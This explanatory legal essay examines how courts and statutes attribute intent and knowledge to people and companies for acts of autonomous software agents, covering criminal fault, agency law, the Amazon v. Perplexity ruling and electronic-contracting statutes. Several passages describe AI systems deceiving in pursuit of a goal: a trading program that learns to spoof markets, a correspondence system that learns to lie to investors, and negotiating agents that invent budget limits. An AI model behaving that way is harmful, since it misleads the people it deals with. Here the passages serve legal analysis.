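# How law attributes intent to actions taken by autonomous software agents

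## What intent means in law and why software makes it hard to find

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew when acting. Someone who kills on purpose commits murder, while someone who kills through carelessness usually commits a lesser crime or none. Whether a false statement to an investor is a crime can depend on whether the speaker knew it was false. Businesses now use software agents, which are programs that act towards a goal without a person reviewing each act, to place orders, set prices, make contracts and write to customers. When a rule depends on a state of mind and a software agent carried out the act, a court has to connect the act to the mind of some person or company. Courts and legislatures have several ways of doing this, some much older than computers.

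Suppose the head of trading at a futures firm instructs a program only to raise profit within a fixed limit on losses, and the program learns from market data how to do so. After some weeks, it settles into a routine of posting a large sell order, which other traders take as a sign that the price will fall. They lower their own prices, and the program buys from them and cancels the large order before anyone can accept it. A person who placed that order meaning to cancel it would be spoofing, which US law prohibits. But nobody at the firm wrote the routine, asked for it or noticed it.

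It is unclear who intended the cancellations. The firm set the program's task and put it into service, so it is both user and deployer. The firm's head of trading wanted profit and gave no thought to cancelled orders. The developer, a separate software company, chose how to train the program and may never have seen this market. The program placed and cancelled the orders in exactly the pattern the prohibition describes, but no court can fine or imprison it.

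### The grades of fault

The usual American vocabulary for intent comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures to adapt. New Jersey, for instance, enacted the Code's four grades of culpability and defined the first in almost the same words (*General requirements of culpability*, New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2022).

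Under the Code, a person acts purposely towards a result if causing it is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk and was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one. If a criminal statute names no mental state, the prosecution must normally prove at least recklessness.

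Small changes to the facts can change which grade of intent applies to the head of trading. This example is only an illustration, because the federal ban on spoofing lies outside the Code. If she asked the developer for large orders that are cancelled before anyone can accept them, cancelling is her conscious object, and she acts purposely even though the program places every order. Telling the program to cancel only when another trader comes close to accepting would probably not help her, since the Code treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm.

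Suppose instead that she didn't ask for this, but she reads a test report in which the program cancelled almost every large order, and switches it on because the profits look good. She acts knowingly. If the report shows the program doing this only occasionally, and she goes ahead without adding a safeguard, she is reckless. If she runs no tests because she never thinks of the danger, though any competent firm would have seen it, she is at most negligent. If she tests carefully and the program first does this after months of live trading, she may not be at fault at all.

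A firm might try to avoid the test report. The Code partly prevents this by treating awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. American courts have a related doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts could apply this doctrine to people who decline to run available tests on an opaque system. The argument depends on the refusal being deliberate, so it would not cover a head of trading who never thought about testing.

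The Code's definition of an act as "a bodily movement" fits software less well. Criminal liability under the Code requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law imposed a duty, and an order sent by a program is not a bodily movement. A prosecutor who kept strictly to this text would have to identify something a person did, such as approving the program or switching it on, or a failure to stop it, and then prove that person's state of mind at that moment. Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy, because people made that decision.

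### Oblique intent and constructive knowledge

A man plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will. English lawyers call this oblique intent, which means foreseeing a result as practically certain without aiming at it.

The leading English decision is *R v Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously. At one point the trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that this was too low a threshold. A person intends a result that he foresees as virtually certain,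 while foresight of a substantial risk belongs to recklessness. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

Under the American *Model Penal Code*, the same state of mind is called knowledge. The Code defines "intentionally" as purposely, so the bomber kills the passengers knowingly but not intentionally. The head of trading who read the damning test report therefore has oblique intent in English law but only knowledge under the Code, and a rule that requires intent could apply to her under one system but not the other. Even in English criminal law, "intent" need not have precisely the same meaning everywhere, as Lord Steyn noted in the main speech in *Woollin*, where he was discussing murder.

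All of this concerns what a person actually foresaw or knew. The law also recognizes constructive knowledge, which it assigns to a person because a reasonable person in that position would have had it. The Supreme Court of the United States distinguished the two in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued the managers of his retirement plans over their investments in hedge funds and private equity. A statute gave him three years to sue from the date he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The managers had disclosed the investments on a website that he visited repeatedly, but he testified that he did not remember reviewing the disclosures. The Court held unanimously that a person has actual knowledge only of what he has in fact become aware of, which does not necessarily include information he received but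 never read.

A trading firm that never opens the daily record of cancelled orders its program sends is in much the same position as Sulyma. Delivery of the records is not enough if the rule requires actual knowledge, but it probably is if constructive knowledge suffices, because a diligent firm would have looked. When a party denies knowledge, the Supreme Court still allows the other side to prove actual knowledge by circumstantial evidence or to argue wilful blindness.

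### Outward conduct in contract, actual states of mind in crime

Courts in contract cases mostly consider what a party's words and conduct conveyed, rather than what the party privately meant. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a farm owner signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. As Gervais and Nay recount, the court held him to the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. There are exceptions, notably where one side claims that the other knew of a mistake.

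English criminal law once tried something like the contract approach and abandoned it. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), a driver had killed a policeman who was clinging to his car, and the House of Lords treated the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the ruling, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. Since then, as Lord Steyn put it in *Woollin*, the mental element of murder has been a subjective question about what was in the mind of the accused. Nobody can observe that directly, so juries ordinarily infer intent from circumstances, as the US Supreme Court accepted in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which Gervais and Nay treat as the classic American statement of the need for a guilty mind.

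The trading program shows how differently contract law and criminal law treat intent. Suppose another trader accepts the large sell order before the program cancels it. In a contract dispute, the firm will find it hard to escape the sale by arguing that nobody there wanted to sell, since the order looked like any other. In a criminal case over the same order, the prosecution has to prove what a particular person wanted or foresaw. Gervais and Nay conclude from the whole range of doctrine that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never described inner mental life. That conclusion fits contract law well but is less convincing for serious crime, since the conviction in *Woollin* failed over what the father had foreseen. They concede that criminal law is the harder case.

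### Four operations

Arguments about software and intent often run together four things that a court or legislature may be doing:

1. Attribution treats an act that software carried out as the act of a particular person. The program sent the order, and the court says that the firm placed it.
2. Imputation treats one person's knowledge or intent as belonging to another person or to a company. The head of trading knew about the cancellations, so the firm knew.
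3. Inference of intent means concluding from evidence that a person actually had a certain purpose or belief. Her messages to the developer and the timing of the cancellations persuade a jury that she wanted the orders to vanish.
4. An objective standard replaces the mental element with a test of conduct against what is reasonable or required. The firm is liable because it ran the program without the checks that a careful firm would have made, whatever anyone there was thinking.

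The following sections are organised around these four operations, and much of the confusion comes from assuming that one accomplishes what another does. Attribution, for example, does not establish a state of mind. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes a company that lets an AI system handle all its correspondence with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, and sends them without any employee checking. English law makes it an offence to induce an investment agreement by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. Even if the company "made" the statements, as the paper assumes for the sake of argument, the prosecution must still show that the company knew they were false, or was aware of the risk that they were and unreasonably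 took it. If no employee knew, there is no knowledge to impute to the company.

Inference and objective standards are easy to confuse because both refer to the reasonable person. A jury may infer that a trader probably realised what the program was doing because any trader would have. She can rebut that inference with evidence that she did not realise. In *Smith* the Lords made such evidence irrelevant. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, closely relate holding people to an external standard to treating them as if they had an intention. In either case the court does not look for anyone's actual state of mind. Ayres and Balkin recommend both techniques for AI, including a presumption that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

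### Written rules and learned strategies

Intent is easiest to find when someone wrote the behaviour down. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and in the older, rule-based kind a person wrote each rule. If the trading program contained an instruction to cancel large sell orders once it had bought, a court could ask why someone wrote that instruction.

A learned strategy is behaviour that a system acquired in training or worked out while running, without anyone having programmed it. The Law Commission's example is AlphaGo, a program that beat professional players of the board game Go. In one match it made a move that expert observers thought unwise but that turned out to be sound. Later versions started with only the rules and trained by playing against themselves. No programmer could have explained the purpose of such a move, because no programmer had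 a purpose in mind for it.

For the question of intent, whether a person composed a system's strategy matters more than whether its behavior is repeatable. Engineers can freeze a trained system so that it responds identically to identical inputs, but its strategy is still one that no person composed.

Gervais and Nay tested how readily such strategies appear. They had two AI systems negotiate a software licence without a script, one told to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. Over 100 sessions, the systems regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints. This was a simulation, and bluffing about a budget is ordinary bargaining, so the results are weak evidence of how often a system's unscripted actions would amount to a serious offence. They are still relevant to whether a deployer can claim not to have expected such behaviour.

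The Law Commission doubts that recklessness would be easy to prove against the company whose correspondence system lied, because the company knew of no particular statement and might have thought the risk remote. Gervais and Nay argue, in effect, that such ignorance becomes less believable as people learn more about how these systems behave. The two sources differ on how specific the awareness must be. A deployer who knows that trained systems sometimes deceive in pursuit of a target is aware of a general risk. A prosecution could easily fail on whether that amounts to awareness of the risk that this system would mislead these investors. Purpose and oblique intent would be even harder to prove, since a vague expectation that something may go wrong falls far short of virtual certainty.

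### Looking for a person behind the program

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, and so can sue, be sued and face prosecution. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software is not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, treated this as settled in its 2026 statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve in *FutureProof* (2026), the statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and holds that it cannot itself be liable. The tort of deceit, which covers knowingly or recklessly false statements, shows most clearly what this means for states of mind. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person is liable in deceit for an AI-generated statement only if that person knew enough about it and intended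 others to act on it, or was reckless about its truth.

Legislatures could make software a legal person, as they did with companies, and the Law Commission raises this as a "potentially radical" option. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission also says that no current system clearly warrants legal personality.

So a court looks for a human being or a company, and there may be many candidates. The Law Commission lists the developer of the model, the suppliers of its training data, the software company that builds it into a product, the seller and the end user. Each may have only part of the relevant knowledge. In the trading example, the developer understands how the program learns but not what it has learned in this market, while the firm can see the orders but has little idea why the program places them. There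 may be no one who had the state of mind an offence requires, which lawyers call a liability gap. The Law Commission does not treat every such gap as a defect, because many harms that people cause without software also leave nobody liable.

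## Agency law: treating the program as its user's instrument

Agency law determines when one person's acts and knowledge count as those of another person or a company. Courts needed these rules because people act through others, and a company can sign, sell or hire only that way. Courts can apply some of the rules to a program fairly easily, but others depend on what the person acting on another's behalf believed, knew or wanted.

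### How one person acts for another

American judges often take agency rules from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that has no binding force of its own. Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal and a legal agent both agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the legal agent owes the principal loyalty.

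Paying for someone's work does not by itself create agency. Deborah DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a website operator published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. She sued the site's commercial sponsor as well as the operator. The sponsor had contributed $8,000, but it had no right to control what the operator published, so it was not liable for the operator's actions.

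A legal agent can bind the principal to a contract in two main ways. The first is actual authority, which exists when the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. The second is apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the legal agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. In a 1917 case that DeMott recounts, a recording company founded by Thomas Edison sent a man to hire singers for recitals. It had told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised payment unconditionally, as was usual in the music business. The company had to honour the promise because the singers had no reason to suspect the restriction.

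A man used an email address at another company's domain to arrange a purchase of scrap railcars, then paid with a cheque for more than $115,000 that bounced. The seller sued the company that had given him the address and lost, because an email address shows some association with a company but not authority to buy railcars for it.

Under sections 2.04 and 7.07, an employer is also liable for torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee with care. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the employer is liable. If the driver was taking the van to visit a friend, the employer will probably not be liable,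 because the driver was on what lawyers call a frolic.

### When the principal is taken to know

Section 5.03 of the Restatement gives a fairly clear general rule for imputation, though DeMott (2003) notes in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that others have called the doctrine disorderly. In the principal's dealings with outsiders, a fact that the legal agent knows or has reason to know counts as notice to the principal if it is material to the legal agent's duties. The rule does not cover facts that the legal agent owes someone else a duty to keep secret.

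Suppose a company sends its property manager to buy a warehouse, and she learns that a neighbour claims to own part of the land. The company has notice of the claim even if she never mentions it. Otherwise, a buyer could avoid notice of such claims by sending someone else to negotiate.

Section 5.04 makes an exception for a legal agent who acts against the principal, intending to serve only her own purposes or another person's. If the seller bribes the manager to push through a purchase that she knows is bad for the company, the seller cannot defend itself by arguing that the company knew everything she knew. However, the law still imputes her knowledge where that is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith, or where the company has ratified what she did or knowingly kept a benefit from it.

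These sections govern notice in civil dealings. Corporate criminal liability has separate rules, which differ between legal systems.

### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

Only a legal person can be a principal or a legal agent, and the definition of "person" in section 1.04 of the Restatement leaves software out. According to the official commentary, computer programs are at present instrumentalities of the persons who use them. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program in this respect to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

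The comparison does not depend on how simple the program is, so it applies even to one that negotiates or trades, though it looks odd there. Agency consists of consent and duties. A legal agent agrees to accept control, owes loyalty, and may have to compensate the principal for disobeying. Software has no legal capacity to agree to any of this and no assets to pay compensation. DeMott considers ships as a possible counterexample, because maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable. But a ship does not appoint or control the lawyer who defends it, and DeMott treats its legal personality as a fiction for purposes of agency law.

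A user therefore cannot disclaim a program's actions because it malfunctioned. According to DeMott, a malfunction has the same agency-law consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither designer nor user anticipated it. She rejects the analogy with an employee on a frolic, who acts for personal purposes rather than the employer's. So the futures firm whose program learned to post and cancel large orders cannot argue that the program was acting for its own purposes. Statutes on electronic contracts also treat programs as tools.

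Treating a program as its user's instrument attributes the program's acts to the user, but it does not attribute a state of mind. Suppose a company replaces the clerk who opens its mail with a program, and a letter arrives warning that goods the company is about to buy are stolen. If the clerk had read the letter, the company would probably have had notice under section 5.03. The program extracts the order number, files the letter and completes the purchase. No one at the company knows about the warning, and the law does not recognise the program as having any knowledge to impute to the company.

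The company may still lose. Under section 1.04, a person also has notice of a fact after receiving an effective notification of it, or if they should know it to fulfil a duty to someone else. A letter delivered to the company's proper address could well qualify. But this kind of notice is closer to constructive knowledge, and a rule that requires actual knowledge would still be met only if a human being knew the fact.

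The same problem arises wherever agency law refers to the legal agent's state of mind. A program has no reasonable belief about what its principal wants, so it cannot have actual authority. Nor can it intend to serve only itself, so the exception in section 5.04 never applies. This matters little for most contracts but a great deal for deceit or fraud.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most prominent ruling to treat a modern software agent as a tool is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States. The three-judge panel based its decision on the wording of a computer crime statute and did not rely on the Restatement.

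Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional assistant that can carry out tasks such as shopping. When a user asks for an item on Amazon.com, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers.

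Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short piece of text that browsing software uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the assistant.

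Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. The federal Act is mainly a criminal statute against hacking, but it lets private parties sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The provision at issue applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's authorisation. This reasoning assumed that Perplexity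 itself was accessing the accounts. The injunction had little practical effect because the appeals court suspended it while it heard the case.

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that its assistant was comparable to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. It argued that the assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from what the user directed, so any intent belonged to the user. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, which would make both the autonomy and the access attributable to Perplexity.

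The panel vacated the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. reasoned that the word "whoever" refers to a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not itself be the one accessing Amazon. The panel also thought that Perplexity was not using the tool to gain entry. The user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

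An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to help Amazon because the court had held a company liable for continuing to have messages sent on Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the court in that case had assumed access and analysed authorisation. The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity enter the site.

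The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the existing record. It left open whether Perplexity's control of the assistant could amount to access on other facts. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and it did not prevent Amazon from restricting its customers through terms of service. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

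The panel also did not decide whose intent counted. Because it found that Perplexity probably did not access anything, it did not need to ask whether Perplexity acted intentionally. Amazon then asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon took this to mean that Perplexity made the access. But if the panel is right that the user makes it, a user who never thought about Amazon may not have accessed it *intentionally*. The law could then attribute the access to the user even though no one had the required intent.

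A trade association for software companies supported Amazon's request for rehearing, arguing in a brief that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its software agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity's assistant and left the panel's decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

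Law firms based practical advice on the way Comet is built. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from Wilson Sonsini, recommends that operators avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. Ropes & Gray warns that a software agent that contacts another company's servers without going through the user's device may get a different legal result. Two shoppers could therefore type the same request with the same intent, and the law might attribute the access to different parties depending on which computer contacted the site. That distinction may be sensible under a statute about entering computers, but it is a poor guide to who intended what.

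In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at what providers do to help their users. He thinks a provider that crosses some "currently invisible line" will become the legally relevant actor. He also asks what the decision means for the users, whom Amazon might now sue instead.

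### Whose instrument is it?

Unlike Perplexity's assistant, which worked for the person typing, a customer service chatbot works for the company that runs it, as a Canadian tribunal confirmed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

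Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation by showing that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy. He did not have to show that anyone at the airline knew the answer was wrong. To prove deceit, he would have had to establish the airline's state of mind as well as attribute the chatbot's statement to it.

Agency law can also apply to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected for all of them. He alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, although it was not the employer for any of the jobs.

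In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed much of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. American employment discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or email program, which an employer might use in hiring but which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025, she preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim together.

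The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday the company, not its software, so the decision is compatible with the Restatement's view of programs as instruments. It shows that a vendor does not escape liability merely because its customers also use the tool, if those customers have delegated part of their own function to the vendor. The decision does much less to establish intent, because Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The surviving claim was for disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of their purpose.

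### Extending agency rules by analogy

Some scholars would go further and apply parts of agency law to software agents themselves. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), Anat Lior argues that the analogy with a legal agent fits AI better than analogies with products, animals or electronic persons. She would hold the people behind an AI system liable as an employer is liable for an employee. In her view, this would compensate victims while still letting the industry develop.

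The attraction of treating a program like an employee is clearest when everyone has been careful. If a firm tests a delivery robot thoroughly and it still injures a pedestrian through behaviour nobody could have foreseen, treating the robot as an instrument makes its movement the firm's act. But the firm was not negligent, so the victim may get nothing. An employer, by contrast, pays for the harm a careless employee causes even when the employer was not at fault.

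The analogy is hard to apply, though, because an employer's liability depends on the employee having committed a tort. A court would therefore have to decide what it means for a robot to be careless. It could use an objective standard and compare the robot's conduct with that of a reasonable person or a reasonable machine. This comparison would not help with deceit, since the court would need to find that the program knew its statement was false.

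In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to diagnose the problems of delegating to software agents. Like a human agent, a software agent exercises discretion, may have information that its user lacks, and may not serve the user's interests. Principals manage human agents by paying them well, monitoring them and suing them, but Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on systems that make decisions quickly, in large numbers and for reasons that people cannot interpret.

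*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, also draws only a partial analogy, because the technical idea of an agent matches some legal conceptions of agency but not others. Both fields recognise that instructions are always incomplete. A legal agent has implied authority to do what is reasonably necessary to carry out a task, and Riedl and Desai see a parallel in efforts to make AI systems act sensibly on imperfectly specified objectives. Computer scientists have paid less attention to two central concerns of agency law, loyalty and the outsiders with whom an agent deals. For example, a shopping assistant can mislead a seller while following its user's instructions.

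Defenders of the instrument view argue that existing rules already hold the right person responsible in most cases, and that extending agency law could give that person new excuses. A user could claim that the program had exceeded its authority or had been on a frolic. DeMott rejects the frolic defence when the program has malfunctioned. Supporters of the analogy could avoid these excuses by borrowing only the rules that make users liable, but they would then have to justify leaving out the limits that make those rules fair to human principals.

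The choice would matter most for imputation. If the law treated an AI system's stored information as knowledge, the company in the Law Commission's example, whose correspondence system learned to send investors false statements, might count as having known that the statements were false. That would close a liability gap, but it would mean convicting a company of knowing something that no human in it knew. The case for extending agency law is much stronger when the issue is who should bear a loss, as in compensating people like the injured pedestrian, than when an offence punishes a guilty mind.

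## Electronic contracting statutes: binding the user without asking what the user had in mind

A contract normally requires agreement, with one side making an offer and the other accepting it. Suppose a café chain's stock program orders paper cups at three in the morning and a wholesaler's program confirms the order. Nobody at either company knows about the sale, so it is hard to say who agreed to it.

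Contract law can partly answer this because courts look mostly at outward conduct. But the seller in *Lucy v. Zehmer* had signed a document, whereas no person at the café chain did anything that night. The wholesaler could reply that the chain's conduct was to install the program and let it place orders, much as the owner of a vending machine offers to sell drinks while asleep. Courts might well have accepted this argument without a statute. Legislatures enacted it mainly so that businesses would not have to wait for courts to rule.

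### The American rules

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the main American statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), for state legislatures to enact, and every state except New York has done so. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. It leaves most of contract law unchanged.

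Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action, or to respond to electronic messages, without review by an individual. Despite the name, this is not a legal agent. The official comment describes it as a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and makes its user generally responsible for the results. The drafters assumed that such programs would follow only preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. They left courts to interpret the definition to fit such programs if they appeared, and did not indicate whether users should then be more or less responsible.

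Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, as when someone buys a book from a website. New Jersey's current code states the rule in the same words (Counsel Stack's *New Jersey Statutes* (2026)).

According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This moves the inquiry from the moment of the order to when someone set up the program and put it to work. The café chain intended to have a program buy its stock, and that answers the objection that nobody intended anything. The chain need not have intended to buy these cups at this price. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

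Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it "was the act of the person". That wording is little help when a program sent the order, but the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws adds in its comment that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agents. The comment gives three examples of purchase orders attributable to the buyer: one that the buyer types, one that an authorised employee types, and one that the buyer's computer issues when stock reaches a programmed level. The buyer can still present evidence of forgery, and the seller can use security procedures, such as passwords or encryption, to show that the order did not come from a hacker.

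Under section 15, a company receives an email once it arrives in readable form in a system the company uses for such messages, even if no individual is aware of it. If a program filed an emailed warning about stolen goods before anyone read it, the company would therefore count as having received the warning but not as knowing about it.

In 2000, Congress passed a matching federal rule in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. Section 101(h) prevents a court from denying effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, so long as their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. That condition makes E-SIGN depend on attribution rules elsewhere, such as section 9 of UETA. A state may replace E-SIGN's general rules with UETA, but it must enact the official version, as *UETA Project*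 (2000), a New Jersey report, points out.

### Errors by people and errors by programs

Section 10 of UETA deals with changes and errors that occur when an electronic message passes between the parties. They may have agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as repeating back every large quantity. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can escape the effect of any error that the other would have caught by following it.

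A special rule also covers human slips. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website can undo the order if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must notify the seller promptly after discovering the error, must return the goods or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and must not have benefited from the goods. A seller can avoid this by adding a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage. The parties cannot contract out of the rule.

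The user of a program that makes the error has no equivalent protection. The drafters call this a "system error" and leave the user to rely on any agreed procedure or on the general law of mistake. The difference seems fair in most cases, since a business that sets up a purchasing program can give it an upper limit, while a shopper has no control over the design of the seller's website. It is less obviously fair to a small business that rents a purchasing system and cannot change it.

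### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts texts that countries can adopt to make their commercial laws more alike. Its Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 recognised contracts made by automated systems (article 12) and covered input errors by people using them (article 14). In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted a fuller set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025).

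The Model Law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Thailand and El Salvador joined the older Convention in 2025, but the Model Law is not among the three model laws that countries enacted that year, as listed in UNCITRAL (2026). A new Commonwealth model law on digital trade is meant to help member countries adopt the Model Law and UNCITRAL's other recent texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, the Model Law is better evidence of what governments could agree on than of how courts rule.

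The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting covers any computer system that can carry out actions without a person needing to review them, including systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. The drafters did not use the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they wanted to avoid suggesting that a system has a will of its own. Under article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it.

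Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure governs between them. A trading platform's rules might, for example, treat every order sent with a member's credentials as that member's order. If there is no agreed procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

That person may not be obvious, because businesses often use systems that someone else built and operates. The guide directs courts to look objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include:

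- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' established practices

Suppose the café chain rents its purchasing program from a software company that runs it on its own servers. The chain sets the stock levels and receives the cups, while the software company collects a monthly fee. The order is almost certainly the chain's. This would be less clear if the software company chose the suppliers and took a commission on each sale, since it would have more control and some of the benefit. Even then, the chain would probably be the user, because the contract was to supply its cafés. If the user is buying on someone else's behalf, agency law determines whether the contract binds that other person.

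The user need not know about the individual operations the system carries out, and a court does not have to determine what the user actually had in mind. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution, so a surprised user must seek relief under other rules, such as the law of mistake. Article 7 also leaves the consequences of attribution to other law, so attributing an order to the chain does not settle whether the chain has to pay.

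### When one side could not have expected the action

Article 8 offers some relief, but it is optional. Some drafters thought that existing law could already handle unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with national contract law. Others thought that some countries would find such a rule useful. UNCITRAL put the whole article in square brackets so that each legislature could choose whether to adopt it.

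The article starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system produces. The other party loses the right to rely on an action only if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

Article 8 does not protect a user who could have foreseen the action, even if it surprised them. Nor does it protect a blameless user if the other party had no reason to notice anything wrong. The article therefore mainly stops people from taking advantage of an output that they can see, or ought to see, is a malfunction or a freak result. A modest surprise is probably not enough, because the drafting discussions described unexpected actions as those where the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

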